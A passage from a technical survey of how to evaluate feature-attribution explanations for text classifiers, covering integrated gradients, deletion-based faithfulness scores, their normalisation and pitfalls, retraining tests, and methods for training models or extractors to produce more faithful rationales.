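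Hiding each example from the model and measuring the effect generally worked best, as expected, because the task can't be solved without the decisive example. Among the gradient methods, the norm of the plain gradient often beat integrated gradients. Larger models were generally harder to explain with gradients, but they were better at naming the decisive example when asked. No method was reliable across all tasks and models, and some often failed even when the model only had to look up a value given earlier in the prompt.

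The comparison isn't quite fair to integrated gradients. Ye and colleagues used it to explain only the probability of the right answer, while for the other attribution methods they subtracted the probability of the answer under the wrong rule, which is usually the better target. They also used a zero reference for integrated gradients, but the layer-normalisation argument does not carry over directly, because Llama-style models normalise a copy of each token's vector and pass the original along beside it, so the original's length still matters.

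Even so, the results weaken the already weak case for trying integrated gradients first on short answers. The gradient's norm is also worth trying for finding the one passage that decided an answer, and hiding passages one at a time is even better if there are few enough of them.

### Questions that integrated gradients cannot answer

Some failures would remain even with a perfect implementation. The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, mentioned earlier, makes this precise. It covers the case where a person sees only the score that integrated gradients, SHAP or another complete and linear method gives a feature, and has to choose between two descriptions of how the model behaves near the actual input, such as that raising the feature raises the output or that it lowers it.

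Two numbers measure how well the person does. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first description when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of accepting the second when that one is true. Both are worst cases over all the models that fit the description. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Someone who ignores the score and tosses a coin gets 0.5 on both, which already reaches this limit.

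The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously within a neighbourhood of its actual value that excludes the reference input. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with a piecewise linear function elsewhere. Linear models do not meet the second assumption.

For any behaviour near the input and any attribution score, the proof constructs a function that has both. The function can vary freely between the neighbourhood of the input and the reference, so it can be adjusted there to produce the chosen score. The score therefore doesn't distinguish the two descriptions, just as it didn't distinguish the three functions with different slopes in the earlier example.

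Bilodeau and colleagues apply this to two practical questions. The first is recourse, such as whether a loan applicant would do better with a higher or lower value of some feature. The second is whether a model is sensitive to a feature it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. The plain gradient can answer the second question for small enough changes, but it isn't guaranteed to for larger ones.

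Attributions also fail outside contrived worst cases. For simple models of the form a·xⁿ − x, with *a* drawn from a normal distribution, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that under certain reference inputs the attribution has the wrong sign for between 25 and 50 per cent of models. In their experiments, integrated gradients and SHAP performed about as well as guessing on almost every dataset. The plain gradient and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets but no better on image datasets.

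The theorem concerns small changes to the input and the worst case over all possible models. Integrated gradients can still beat random rankings on deletion scores, because those scores measure the effect of removing whole words, averaged over many texts on an ordinary trained model.

The theorem matters for text when the question is how rewording would change a prediction. Suppose integrated gradients gives a high score to "3" in a review containing "3 out of 10". The score may correctly indicate that the prediction depends on the rating being there, but it doesn't indicate whether "4 out of 10" would change the prediction, or in which direction.

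Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on the changed inputs. This answers such questions, but it can take many runs when features are continuous. They estimate that checking ten features for sensitivity with more than 90 per cent reliability takes about 20,000 runs, if the model's steepness is limited. Text often takes few runs. For example, trying the other nine whole-number ratings takes nine.

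### Random weights and tied deletion scores

An attribution can also reflect the network's design or the text itself more than anything the model has learned. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed checking for this by replacing the trained weights with random ones and computing the attribution again. If the ranking of tokens barely changes, it can't be evidence of what the model learned. A ranking that passes this check depends on the trained weights but can still be wrong.

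*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026) applies a version of this check to neural networks that plan delivery routes for 50 customers. Afifi disturbed the data of the customer the gradient ranked first and recorded how often the network chose a different next stop, rather than comparing rankings.

| Encoder | Choice changed, trained weights | Choice changed, random weights | Fall in log-probability, trained | Fall in log-probability, random |
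|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 47% | 27% | 6.18 | 0.01 |
| Graph | 49% | 12% | 7.65 | −0.32 |
| Graph with mixture of experts | 47% | 14% | 7.28 | −0.40 |

Afifi concludes that part of the attention network's attribution comes from its architecture, since random weights still gave more than half as many changes in the chosen stop as trained ones. There may be a less worrying explanation, because disturbing the top customer in the random attention network lowered the log-probability of the chosen stop by only 0.01 on average. If a random network rates many stops almost equally, a tiny disturbance is enough to change its choice, whether or not the attribution is any good.

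In the study's comparison of methods, the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT changed the chosen stop at rates within two percentage points of one another, averaged over all the networks. Yet they attributed the network's choices to different features. For the attention networks, the gradient assigned about 60 per cent of its total score to vehicle capacity and customer demand, while integrated gradients assigned more than 40 per cent to delivery time windows. DeepLIFT assigned its largest share to a group of features that includes the current state of the route.

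The tie is possible because the test disturbs whole customers, each with a location, a demand and a time window. It can't distinguish between methods that agree on the customer but disagree on which of these attributes mattered. Similarly, a test that deletes whole sentences of text can confirm that a method found the right sentence, but it can't show which word in that sentence the model relied on.

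These failures are accidental, but someone can also deliberately train a model to have misleading gradients while keeping its predictions much the same.

### How each failure shows

A highlight looks just as convincing when it has missed something the model uses, so finding omissions requires further runs of the model. Anyone who can retrain the model can also plant a cue of the kind they are worried about and check whether the highlight includes it. The result applies directly to the retrained model and that kind of cue, and only indirectly to the original model.

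| Failure | Sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation cancels the scores | Zero-reference integrated gradients ranks tokens just as gradient times input does, and the convergence gap stays large however many steps it takes | Use a mask reference or the gradient's norm, or treat the denominators as constants |
| The sign of a score is wrong | Deleting one of the lowest-ranked words sharply lowers the predicted class's probability | Compare the ranking with one based on the gradient's norm |
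| The rationale contains only part of a cue | The prediction survives when the highlighted word is kept and changes when an unhighlighted word goes | Delete words in pairs |
| The question is about rewording | Swapping a word for a close alternative moves the output in a direction the score did not suggest | Run the model on the alternatives |
| The ranking reflects the architecture | A copy of the model with random weights gives nearly the same ranking | Discard the attribution |
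| The deletion test is too coarse | Methods with equal scores highlight different words | Delete smaller units |
| Someone has manipulated the gradients | Deleting words has large effects that no gradient method predicts | Rely on deletions and replacements |

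## When deletion scores mislead

Most checks for a faulty attribution involve deleting words and running the model again, so they are only as reliable as deletion scores. A ranking can score badly even though it correctly reflects the model, or score well even though it gets the model backwards.

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, give examples small enough to check by hand. Two models each take four inputs, which are 1 when present and 0 when absent:

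OR model = 0.7 · (x₁ or x₂) + 0.3 · (x₃ or x₄)

AND model = 0.7 · (x₁ and x₂) + 0.3 · (x₃ and x₄)

Both models output 1 when all four inputs are present. A ranking's comprehensiveness is the average drop from that output as the inputs are removed one at a time in ranked order. The best ranking for the OR model starts with x₁ and x₂. The drops are 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1, so comprehensiveness is 0.6. The worst ranking for the AND model starts with x₃ and x₄. The drops are 0.3, 0.3, 1 and 1, so comprehensiveness is 0.65, which is higher than for the OR model's best ranking.

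### Comparing scores between models

The same thing happens without interactions, as in a linear model, where the correct attribution is each input times its weight. Edin and colleagues compare a model with weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 to one with weights 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. With all inputs at 1, the correct attribution has a comprehensiveness of 0.75 and a sufficiency of 0.50 on the first model, and 0.90 and 0.35 on the second. It scores worse on the first model only because that model relies on more inputs.

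The normalised scores that Chrysostomou and Aletras used do not solve this. They divide by the fall in output when the whole text disappears, and that fall is 1 in all four of these models. Edin and colleagues instead compare a score with the lowest and highest that any ranking could get on the same model and text:

normalised score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible).

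The correct attribution now has a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 0 on both linear models. For short texts, a program can try every ranking to find the limits. For longer ones, Edin and colleagues use beam search, once for each limit. With BERT, this took about a minute for a text of 100 features and ten minutes for one of 512 tokens. Models trained on AG News, a dataset of news articles, needed a much wider search than the others.

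The limits differ a lot between real models. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible score averaged about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and about 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp, so a score of 0.25 is close to the best possible for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

Normalisation mostly preserves the order of attribution methods on a single model. Edin and colleagues measured this with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical. Across five datasets, the correlation between raw and normalised rankings was 0.81 to 0.99 for attribution methods but fell as low as 0.25 for models. Raw scores are therefore risky for choosing between models, even two copies trained from different random seeds. The UNIREX comparison of integrated gradients with random and human rankings used raw scores from four separately trained models, so differences in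 those models' score limits may explain some of its results.

### Texts with holes

The limits also come from texts with missing words, so normalisation can't correct for strange behaviour on such texts. Critics often complain that the output could have changed either because information was missing or because the text looked odd, and that nobody can tell which. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) finds this argument too weak because, for a single trained model, only the input changed, so the cause is not ambiguous.

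Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but on text unlike its training data, a model's output also depends on its random starting weights and other details that nobody meant to explain.

One example from the literature is a BERT model trained to classify single words by sentiment. Masking the word leaves only a mask token, an input that never appeared in the training data. Suppose one copy of the model gives this input a 0.9 probability of being positive, and another gives it 0.2. If both copies rate a word at 0.95, its comprehensiveness (the drop in probability when it is masked) is 0.05 in the first and 0.75 in the second, even if both learned exactly the same thing about the word.

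As a remedy, Hase and colleagues propose adding texts with missing tokens to the training data, which they call counterfactual training. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy that has the same label but keeps only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the tokens. Accuracy on complete texts fell by only 0.7 percentage points on average, while accuracy on texts with missing tokens rose by up to 22.9 points.

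The deletion scores changed too. The table gives comprehensiveness for BERT, in percentage points, with and without counterfactual training. Random search tries random sets of tokens, using up to about 1,000 passes through the model, and keeps the set that scores best.

| Dataset | Integrated gradients, ordinary model | Integrated gradients, counterfactual training | Random search, ordinary model | Random search, counterfactual training |
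|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.0 | 43.2 | 87.4 | 84.6 |
| BoolQ | 16.8 | 12.2 | 55.8 | 31.6 |
| Evidence Inference | 26.5 | 20.9 | 42.8 | 26.5 |
| FEVER | 17.8 | 13.7 | 32.5 | 18.8 |
| MultiRC | 15.5 | 11.8 | 35.3 | 22.2 |

Random search loses up to 24 points. Hase and colleagues conclude that high scores are easier to reach on ordinary models because it is easier to find a set of words whose removal pushes the probability towards 0 or 1. Some of a rationale's apparent quality on an ordinary model may therefore come from how the model reacts to missing words.

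Integrated gradients does worse than random search on all five datasets, on both scores and with both kinds of training. This doesn't mean it is worse than chance, because random search makes many attempts and keeps the one that scores best, while a random control ranking gets only one attempt. The result mainly shows that searching for a high score can produce one without any formula for importance.

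Hase and colleagues recommend searching for the best-scoring rationale, provided the model has had counterfactual training. Their search method starts from ten random sets of words and improves each through small changes. It was the only method that consistently beat random search. The recommendation makes sense for finding a small set of words that preserves the prediction, but a score that the search has optimised is no longer independent evidence of faithfulness. Counterfactual training also produces a new model, so it cannot help an auditor who has to explain a finished one.

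### Deleting, masking or replacing

Hase and colleagues also tested which way of removing tokens disturbs a model least. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI and SST-2, removed the same random tokens in five ways, and measured accuracy. Any difference in accuracy between the five ways therefore had to come from what was left in the tokens' place.

Replacing removed tokens with the mask token worked well, as did blocking attention to their positions. For BERT on SST-2, zero embeddings lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than mask tokens did. For RoBERTa on SST-2, deleting the tokens lowered it by up to 4.72 points more than blocking attention to them. Averaging over another model's guesses for the missing words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best option, perhaps because a fluent guess can change what the text says.

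ERASER's standard scores delete tokens, which disrupts an ordinary model more than some other removal methods do. Counterfactual training nearly eliminated the differences between the removal methods it covered, though the averaging method took too much compute to include. For a model that is already trained, it is safest to report both deletion and masking scores, especially since Basu and Chakraborty found that rationales that beat random ones under one removal method could lose to them under another.

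### Soft scores and unequal amounts of text

Ordinary deletion scores treat all selected tokens alike, even when their attribution scores differ. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, propose soft versions that damage each token by an amount that depends on its attribution score. For a token with score *a*, on a scale from 0 to 1, soft sufficiency keeps each coordinate of the embedding with probability *a* and otherwise sets it to 0. Soft comprehensiveness instead keeps each coordinate with probability 1 − *a*. Both scores are normalised by a blank input, as in Chrysostomou and Aletras, and higher is better for both.

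The drawback is that the amount of surviving text now depends on the size of the attribution scores. An attribution that gives every token a score of 1 doesn't distinguish any token from any other, yet it gets a perfect 1 on both soft metrics. Soft sufficiency keeps the entire text, so the probability doesn't fall. Soft comprehensiveness erases the entire text, so the probability falls as far as it does for a blank input.

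*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* reports a real case, using a version of the soft scores for generative models. On IMDB reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average, while integrated gradients kept 18. Random scores also had better soft sufficiency, at 0.132 against 0.089 for integrated gradients.

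The paper's solution is to raise every attribution score to a power α, chosen so that the scores average a fixed target. Scores of 0.81 and 0.25, for example, average 0.53. If the target is 0.7, α = 0.5 turns them into 0.9 and 0.5, which average 0.7 and keep the same order. The test then keeps the same expected amount of text for every attribution and repeats this for targets from 0.05 to 0.95.

With this correction, integrated gradients beat random scores on sufficiency for both language models in the main comparison, by 0.504 to 0.427 and by 0.458 to 0.365. On comprehensiveness, it won for one model and tied for the other. In most cases, however, the attribution methods beat random scores only when the target was above 0.5. The paper leaves open whether the models needed more context or the attributions ranked their top tokens in the wrong order. Either way, the result is discouraging for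 highlights of 5 or 10 per cent.

Ordinary deletion scores have a similar problem when rationales differ in length, for instance because a threshold selected the tokens. Deleting a longer rationale removes more text, and keeping only that rationale leaves more text, so both scores tend to improve.

### Diagnosticity

With so many versions of the scores, researchers need a way to test the metrics themselves. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (a different group from the UNIREX team), define a metric's diagnosticity as the probability that it gives the better score to the more faithful of two explanations:

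diagnosticity = P(metric ranks u above v | u is more faithful than v).

Nobody knows for certain which of two explanations is more faithful. Chan, Kong and Liang therefore take one explanation, u, from an attribution method and use random scores for the other, v, assuming that u is very likely more faithful. They prove that if the probability that u is not more faithful is less than ε, their estimate of diagnosticity is off by less than ε.

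The sample contained 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets and two models. The attributions came from LIME, single-word deletion, the gradient and integrated gradients. The correlation metrics in the table compare the attribution scores with the model's probabilities as tokens are removed or restored.

| Metric | Diagnosticity, BERT (%) | Diagnosticity, CNN (%) | Average model runs per text |
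|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7 | 75.5 | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6 | 75.1 | 5 |
| Monotonicity (correlation as tokens return) | 73.3 | 74.9 | 87 |
| Correlation as tokens disappear | 66.9 | 71.0 | 87 |
| Share of tokens to delete before the label changes | 67.6 | 64.0 | 39 |
| Whether deleting the top token changes the label | 8.1 | 10.5 | 1 |

The figures in the last row look worse than guessing, but most of those pairs are probably ties. Deleting one token seldom changes the label, and a tie counts as a failure.

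Metrics with similar diagnosticity can still rank attributions differently for a particular text. Of four attributions for the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", single-word deletion ranked first and LIME last by sufficiency, but they swapped places when ranked by the share of tokens needed to change the label.

Zhao and Aletras used diagnosticity to compare ordinary and soft scores. Average diagnosticity was 0.394 for normalised comprehensiveness and 0.529 for its soft version, and 0.349 for normalised sufficiency and 0.462 for its soft version. The soft versions did better for all five attribution methods they tested, including integrated gradients, but soft comprehensiveness did worse on MultiRC and soft sufficiency did worse on AG News.

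These numbers are hard to reconcile with the earlier study's. For BERT on SST, comprehensiveness has a diagnosticity of 75 per cent in one study and 41 per cent in the other. Zhao and Aletras used some different attribution methods, and their normalised scores set negative values to zero, which can create ties. Neither difference obviously explains such a large gap. Diagnosticity evidently depends on the experiment as well as the metric. Even the best average, 0.529, is only just above the 0.5 expected by chance.

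In an example from Zhao and Aletras, a random rationale scores higher than an attribution on a medical abstract about the blood-pressure drug aliskiren. DeepLIFT's top 20 per cent of tokens includes "aliskiren" several times, along with repeated words such as "from" and "in". Its normalised comprehensiveness is 0.813, and the random rationale's is 0.853. Zhao and Aletras suggest that the random rationale may have done well because its words were more varied. The model may also be fragile, since removing a random fifth of the abstract did 85 per cent as much damage to the prediction as blanking out all of it.

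In another example, a news report on a softball match, integrated gradients gave all the tokens nearly equal scores. Its comprehensiveness was 0.186, against 0.194 for a random baseline. If the model weighed all the tokens about equally, the attribution was faithful despite scoring below random.

Zhao and Aletras found that normalised scores generally rise as rationales get longer, while diagnosticity, the metric's ability to distinguish an attribution from random tokens, tends to fall. Choosing the length with the highest score could therefore mean choosing one at which the metric makes this distinction poorly.

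Diagnosticity's main weakness is that it assumes attributions are more faithful than random scores. Basu and Chakraborty found that random rationales beat gradients on some language models, and for those models a metric that ranks the random scores higher may be right. If the assumption fails in a quarter of pairs, the diagnosticity score could be off by as much as 25 percentage points, more than the gap between any two of the first five metrics in the table. Soft scores may also have benefited from unequal amounts of text. DeepLIFT's soft scores in the aliskiren example are 0.984 and 0.904, and large attribution scores on most tokens would produce that pattern.

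A better test would use pairs in which one explanation is known to be wrong. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, made such pairs for written explanations by editing facts inside language models, so that two versions of a model gave the same answer for different reasons. Each metric they tested for written explanations often failed to beat a random baseline.

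### Retraining the model

Another way to deal with texts that have holes is to train a new model on them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced this test for images under the name ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". Applied to text, it works as follows:

1. Rank the tokens of every text in the dataset.
2. Mask the top 10 per cent in each text.
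3. Train a new model on the masked data and measure its performance on masked test data.
4. Do the same with random tokens, and repeat both for 20 per cent, 30 per cent and so on.

If performance falls further than with random masking, the attribution picks out useful information. On several large image datasets, many popular methods did no better than random masking.

A failed test is harder to interpret. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." After the test masks "great", the second sentence still reveals the sentiment, so a retrained model can do just as well. The paper's recursive version of the test recomputes the attribution on each retrained model before masking more tokens. With "great" masked, a faithful attribution should find "liked", and the next round masks that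 too.

Madsen and colleagues applied the recursive test to RoBERTa and a recurrent network on eight datasets. No attribution method was consistently the most faithful, and the ranking depended on both the model and the task. They concluded that integrated gradients was rarely worth the extra computation. However, they used a zero reference, which may be a poor choice for a transformer.

*GANMEX* (2020) points out that ordinary deletion measures one particular model, while ROAR, which retrains after deletion, measures a series of new ones and is closer to a test of whether an attribution finds the important features of the dataset. Suppose every positive review contains both "funny" and "charming", but the original model uses only "funny". A faithful attribution highlights "funny", but when that word is masked, the retrained model learns "charming" and performs just as well, so the attribution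 looks useless. An attribution that highlighted both words would score better, even though the original model doesn't use "charming". The recursive version of ROAR can find "charming" by computing attributions for the retrained model, but it then combines explanations of two different models.

The masks can also leak information. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that a retrained model can use the positions of missing pixels as a cue. In text, if masking by attribution tended to remove early words from positive reviews and late words from negative ones, the positions of the missing words would reveal the label. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR is also biased towards blurry attributions and recommends more caution in using it as a benchmark.

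*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) keeps the recursive test but avoids retraining at every step. It fine-tunes a single model to handle masked texts, much as Hase and colleagues do, and checks at each step that the masked text still resembles the training data. The result applies to the model under test, but only if that model was fine-tuned this way.

### Different meanings of faithfulness

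Some disagreements between metrics would remain even with perfect measurements. Shanklin and colleagues sort eight metrics into three groups, each based on a different interpretation of what an explanation claims. Correspondence metrics test whether attribution scores predict the size of changes in the output. Dependence metrics, such as comprehensiveness, test whether disturbing the selected features changes the output. The remaining group, which includes sufficiency, tests whether the selected features are enough or whether the others can change without much effect on the output.

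They construct a model with four inputs, and three attributions for it, in which all three kinds of claim conflict. The table gives their results, scaled so that the model's output on the full input is 1. Prediction error is the average squared difference between an attribution's scores and the effects of removing single inputs.

| Attribution's top two inputs | Prediction error (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
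|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| x₃ and x₄ | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

A different attribution scores best on each metric. The attribution that exactly predicts the effect of removing any single input gives the worst two-input rationale on both deletion scores, because the inputs interact when several are removed together.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of the explanation must determine which metric to use. Their main example is the notice a US lender sends to a rejected applicant. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The two interacting factors each get a Shapley value of 2, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the credit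 history alone would lower the log-odds by 4. If the credit history was recorded incorrectly, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

A metric that tests one correction at a time would favour a rationale that names one of the two interacting factors. But if either factor alone were enough for the full penalty, the metric would miss both. Anyone reporting a faithfulness score should therefore state what the score measures.

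### The case for deletion scores

Deletion scores still have several advantages. They test the model being explained, one text at a time, and their meaning is easy to state. In Chan, Kong and Liang's comparison, they also had the highest average diagnosticity and needed few model runs.

Many alternatives share the same weaknesses. Edin and colleagues expect metrics based on label changes to favour models that use few features, because changing their labels takes fewer deletions. No attribution can satisfy Sensitivity-n when either of two words is enough for the prediction.

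A deletion test measures how a finished model responds when certain words are missing, even if the damaged text looks unnatural to a person. The result becomes misleading when someone treats it as a complete account of what the model learned.

### A checking routine

A report on a rationale's faithfulness should give both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, at each cut-off and on average, along with both scores for random rationales of equal length. It should also give the probabilities for the full text and a blank input, and results for both deletion and masking. Comparisons between models should also include Edin and colleagues' normalised scores. Retraining results should go under a separate heading because they describe the dataset and a series of new models.

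Several patterns should make a reader distrust the scores:

- **Random rationales score almost as well as the attribution.** The evidence may be spread over many words, the rationale may be full of repeats, or the model may react badly to any missing text. Treating all copies of a word as one unit and testing again can rule out repeats.
- **Masking and deletion put two attributions in opposite orders.** The scores then don't establish which attribution is more faithful.
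- **Comprehensiveness and sufficiency disagree.** The model may have redundant evidence or need several words together.
- **One model looks easier to explain than another on raw scores alone.** The models may have different limits.
- **Both soft scores are close to 1.** The attribution may have given high scores to nearly every token.
- **A search chose the rationale by the same score that the report cites.** Another test, such as a planted cue, has to supply the evidence of faithfulness.

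## Training the model or an extractor for better rationales

A developer who can still train a model can change the task model so that its attributions score better. They can also train a separate extractor that is faster than a fixed attribution formula and chooses words more like the ones people would mark. The results need careful checking because some of these methods improve a deletion score without making the rationale more informative.

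### Adjusting the task model to suit its attribution

If a model doesn't need a word, the gradient for that word should be close to zero. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, turn this idea into a training method. At each training step, they compute the gradients, replace the words with the lowest scores, and penalise the model if its output changes. Each replaced word becomes a copy of the previous high-scoring word, so the text keeps its length. The loss is

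L = CE(f(x), y) + λ · KL(f(x) ‖ f(x̃)).

CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which is minus the log of the probability of the correct label y. x̃ is the altered text, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. The method doubles the memory each batch needs, and on an image dataset each pass through the training data took 75 seconds instead of 24.

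For a recurrent network on film reviews, the training raised the comprehensiveness of integrated gradients from 0.265 to 0.306 and improved sufficiency from 0.054 to 0.002. On e-SNLI, sufficiency improved from 0.461 to 0.419 but was still worse than the random ranking's 0.366. Some of the improvement may not come from better rationales, because a model that has learned to give the same answer when words are missing will tend to have better sufficiency for any selection. Ismail and colleagues report one random score per dataset instead of one for each model, so their results can't rule this out.

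Chan and colleagues train the task model on both deletion scores directly. Write CE(x) for the cross-entropy of the correct label on text x, and r for the rationale. Their losses are

L_comp = max(−m_c, CE(x) − CE(x without r)) + m_c

L_suff = max(−m_s, CE(r alone) − CE(x)) + m_s.

The margins m_c and m_s stop the losses from falling without limit. The losses use the correct label because the predicted one can change during training. In the toy sentiment model, with "positive" as the correct label and "funny" as the rationale, the cross-entropy is 0.079 for the full text and 0.974 without "funny". With a margin of 1, L_comp is −0.895 + 1 = 0.105. Training can reduce L_comp by making the model less confident in "positive" when "funny" is missing, until the gap between the two cross-entropies reaches 1.

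The full objective averages both losses over the cut-offs and adds them to the ordinary task loss:

L = L_task + α_c · L_comp + α_s · L_suff + α_p · L_plaus.

The α values are weights, and L_plaus, which applies only to learned extractors, rewards agreement with human highlights.

The top-k% rule prevents these losses from improving the ranking directly. At k = 25, the toy model's rationale is "funny". Lowering that word's score from 3 to 2.9 leaves the selection and the loss unchanged, so the derivative of the loss with respect to the score is zero. If another word overtakes "funny", the selection changes abruptly, and the loss has no derivative at that point. Backpropagation therefore provides no information about which scores to raise or lower. It can still change how the task model responds to the shortened texts, so training adapts the model to the rationale, which is also why even random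 scores did fairly well on a model trained to suit them.

The table compares three ways of training BigBird, all explained with three-step integrated gradients. Each cell gives comprehensiveness, then sufficiency.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Saliency-guided training | UNIREX losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.119 / 0.258 | 0.147 / 0.113 | 0.292 / 0.171 |
| Movies | 0.134 / 0.219 | 0.124 / 0.071 | 0.505 / 0.122 |
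| CoS-E | 0.216 / 0.378 | 0.197 / 0.324 | 0.297 / 0.286 |
| MultiRC | 0.162 / 0.222 | 0.214 / 0.033 | 0.505 / −0.071 |
| e-SNLI | 0.308 / 0.414 | 0.288 / 0.361 | 0.330 / 0.383 |

Saliency-guided training improves sufficiency on every dataset but comprehensiveness on only two, as expected, because its penalty does not measure the effect of removing the important words. The UNIREX losses improve both scores on every dataset. They lower F1 by 3.6 points on MultiRC, 2.0 on Movies, and less than one point on the other datasets.

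### Imitating the attribution with a faster model

If an attribution method is good but slow, a second model can learn to predict its scores, as in L2E (Situ et al., 2021). L2E doesn't change the task model, so the model's accuracy stays the same. *Learning to Explain* (2018), which describes a different method despite the similar name, notes that a trained explainer needs one forward pass per text, while LIME and Kernel SHAP need thousands of runs of the original model.

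A model trained to imitate an attribution method can reproduce that method's faults and add its own errors, so its faithfulness needs a separate test. The available results are hard to interpret. When Chan and colleagues trained L2E to copy integrated gradients, its comprehensiveness was at most 0.012 and its sufficiency at most 0.042 on all five datasets. Taken literally, these scores mean that the task model's output barely changed whether the chosen words or all the others were removed. A measurement error seems more likely, because such a result is implausible for SST, where the smallest cut-offs keep at most one word and every other post hoc method had a sufficiency of at least 0.256 on the same kind of model.

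These odd figures also distort the study's summary score. The study rescales each measure so that the worst method in the comparison gets 0 and the best gets 1, then averages the results. Near-zero sufficiency counts as excellent, so L2E scores as more faithful than integrated gradients on four of the five datasets, even though deleting its rationales has almost no effect.

### Giving the predictor only the selected words

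*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) avoids having to work out which words a model used by showing it only selected words. Its system, FRESH, first trains a support model on the task with full texts. An extractor then selects words using the support model's gradients or attention, either with a fixed rule such as top-k% or with a trained network. Finally, a separate predictor learns the task and makes its predictions from the selected words alone.

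The table shows the F1 score of the predictor when the top-k% rule makes the selection.

| Dataset (share of text kept) | Full text | Gradient | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (20%) | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| AG News (20%) | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Evidence Inference (10%) | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Movies (30%) | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| MultiRC (20%) | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

Performance barely drops on long film reviews, but it drops a lot on SST sentences, which shrink to about three words. Chan and colleagues had similar trouble with a version that used integrated gradients. Its F1 on e-SNLI was 72.9, compared with 90.8 for an ordinary model, and its accuracy on CoS-E fell from 63.6 to 24.8 per cent, not far above chance.

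Sufficiency is exactly zero for such a system, because the predictor receives the same words either way. A predictor that always received random words would also score zero, so the score doesn't show that the selection was good.

Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH can't explain why it selected a rationale or how the predictor used it. The selection might also carry information. An extractor with access to the whole review could select a comma for every positive review and a full stop for every negative one. The predictor could learn this code and classify well from rationales that contain no evidence. Training the parts separately makes such a code unlikely, but the guarantee doesn't exclude it.

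People can check whether the selected words contain ordinary evidence by trying the task with only those words. Annotators correctly classified 92 per cent of film reviews from unbroken spans selected by FRESH, compared with 84 per cent from random spans. On MultiRC, the figures were 69 and 65 per cent, so the selected spans were only slightly more informative than random ones.

### Training an extractor alongside the task model

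UNIREX can also replace integrated gradients with a learned extractor. This is either a second transformer with its own encoder or a small output layer on the task model's encoder. The plausibility loss trains it to predict human highlights, normally with binary cross-entropy:

L_plaus = −Σ [hₜ log qₜ + (1 − hₜ) log(1 − qₜ)].

Here hₜ is 1 if annotators marked token t and 0 otherwise, and qₜ is the extractor's predicted probability that token t is marked. Chan and colleagues print only the first term, but an extractor could minimise that term by marking every token.

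Because the top-k% cut blocks the gradient, an extractor with its own encoder learns only from the human highlights and gets no direct information about which words the task model uses. The faithfulness losses train the task model to rely on the words the extractor picks. With a shared encoder, all the losses affect the encoder, so the extractor and the task model can adapt to each other.

The results on SST show the effect:

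| Extractor and training | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | AUPRC against gold rationales | Task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own encoder, plausibility loss only | 0.142 | 0.255 | 84.4 | 94.9 |
| Own encoder, all losses | 0.319 | 0.167 | 85.8 | 93.8 |
| Shared encoder, all losses | 0.302 | 0.113 | 82.6 | 93.7 |

The first two extractors agree with the human highlights almost equally well, but the one trained with the faithfulness losses has more than twice the comprehensiveness. Most of that gain probably comes from the change in the task model. Without those losses, a rationale can be very convincing but have little effect on the prediction. On Movies, the extractor trained only for plausibility had an AUPRC of 94.3, but removing its rationales lowered the predicted probability by only 0.024.

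The main benefits of an extractor with its own encoder, compared with integrated gradients on a model trained for faithfulness, are plausibility and speed. On SST, its rationales are far closer to human highlights (85.8 against 48.1), and it takes 0.85 milliseconds per sentence, about a ninth of the time of three-step integrated gradients. Its comprehensiveness on SST is only 0.027 higher, well within the variation between training runs. Integrated gradients is much more faithful on Movies and MultiRC, with a comprehensiveness of 0.505 on both, compared with 0.283 and 0.135 for the extractor.

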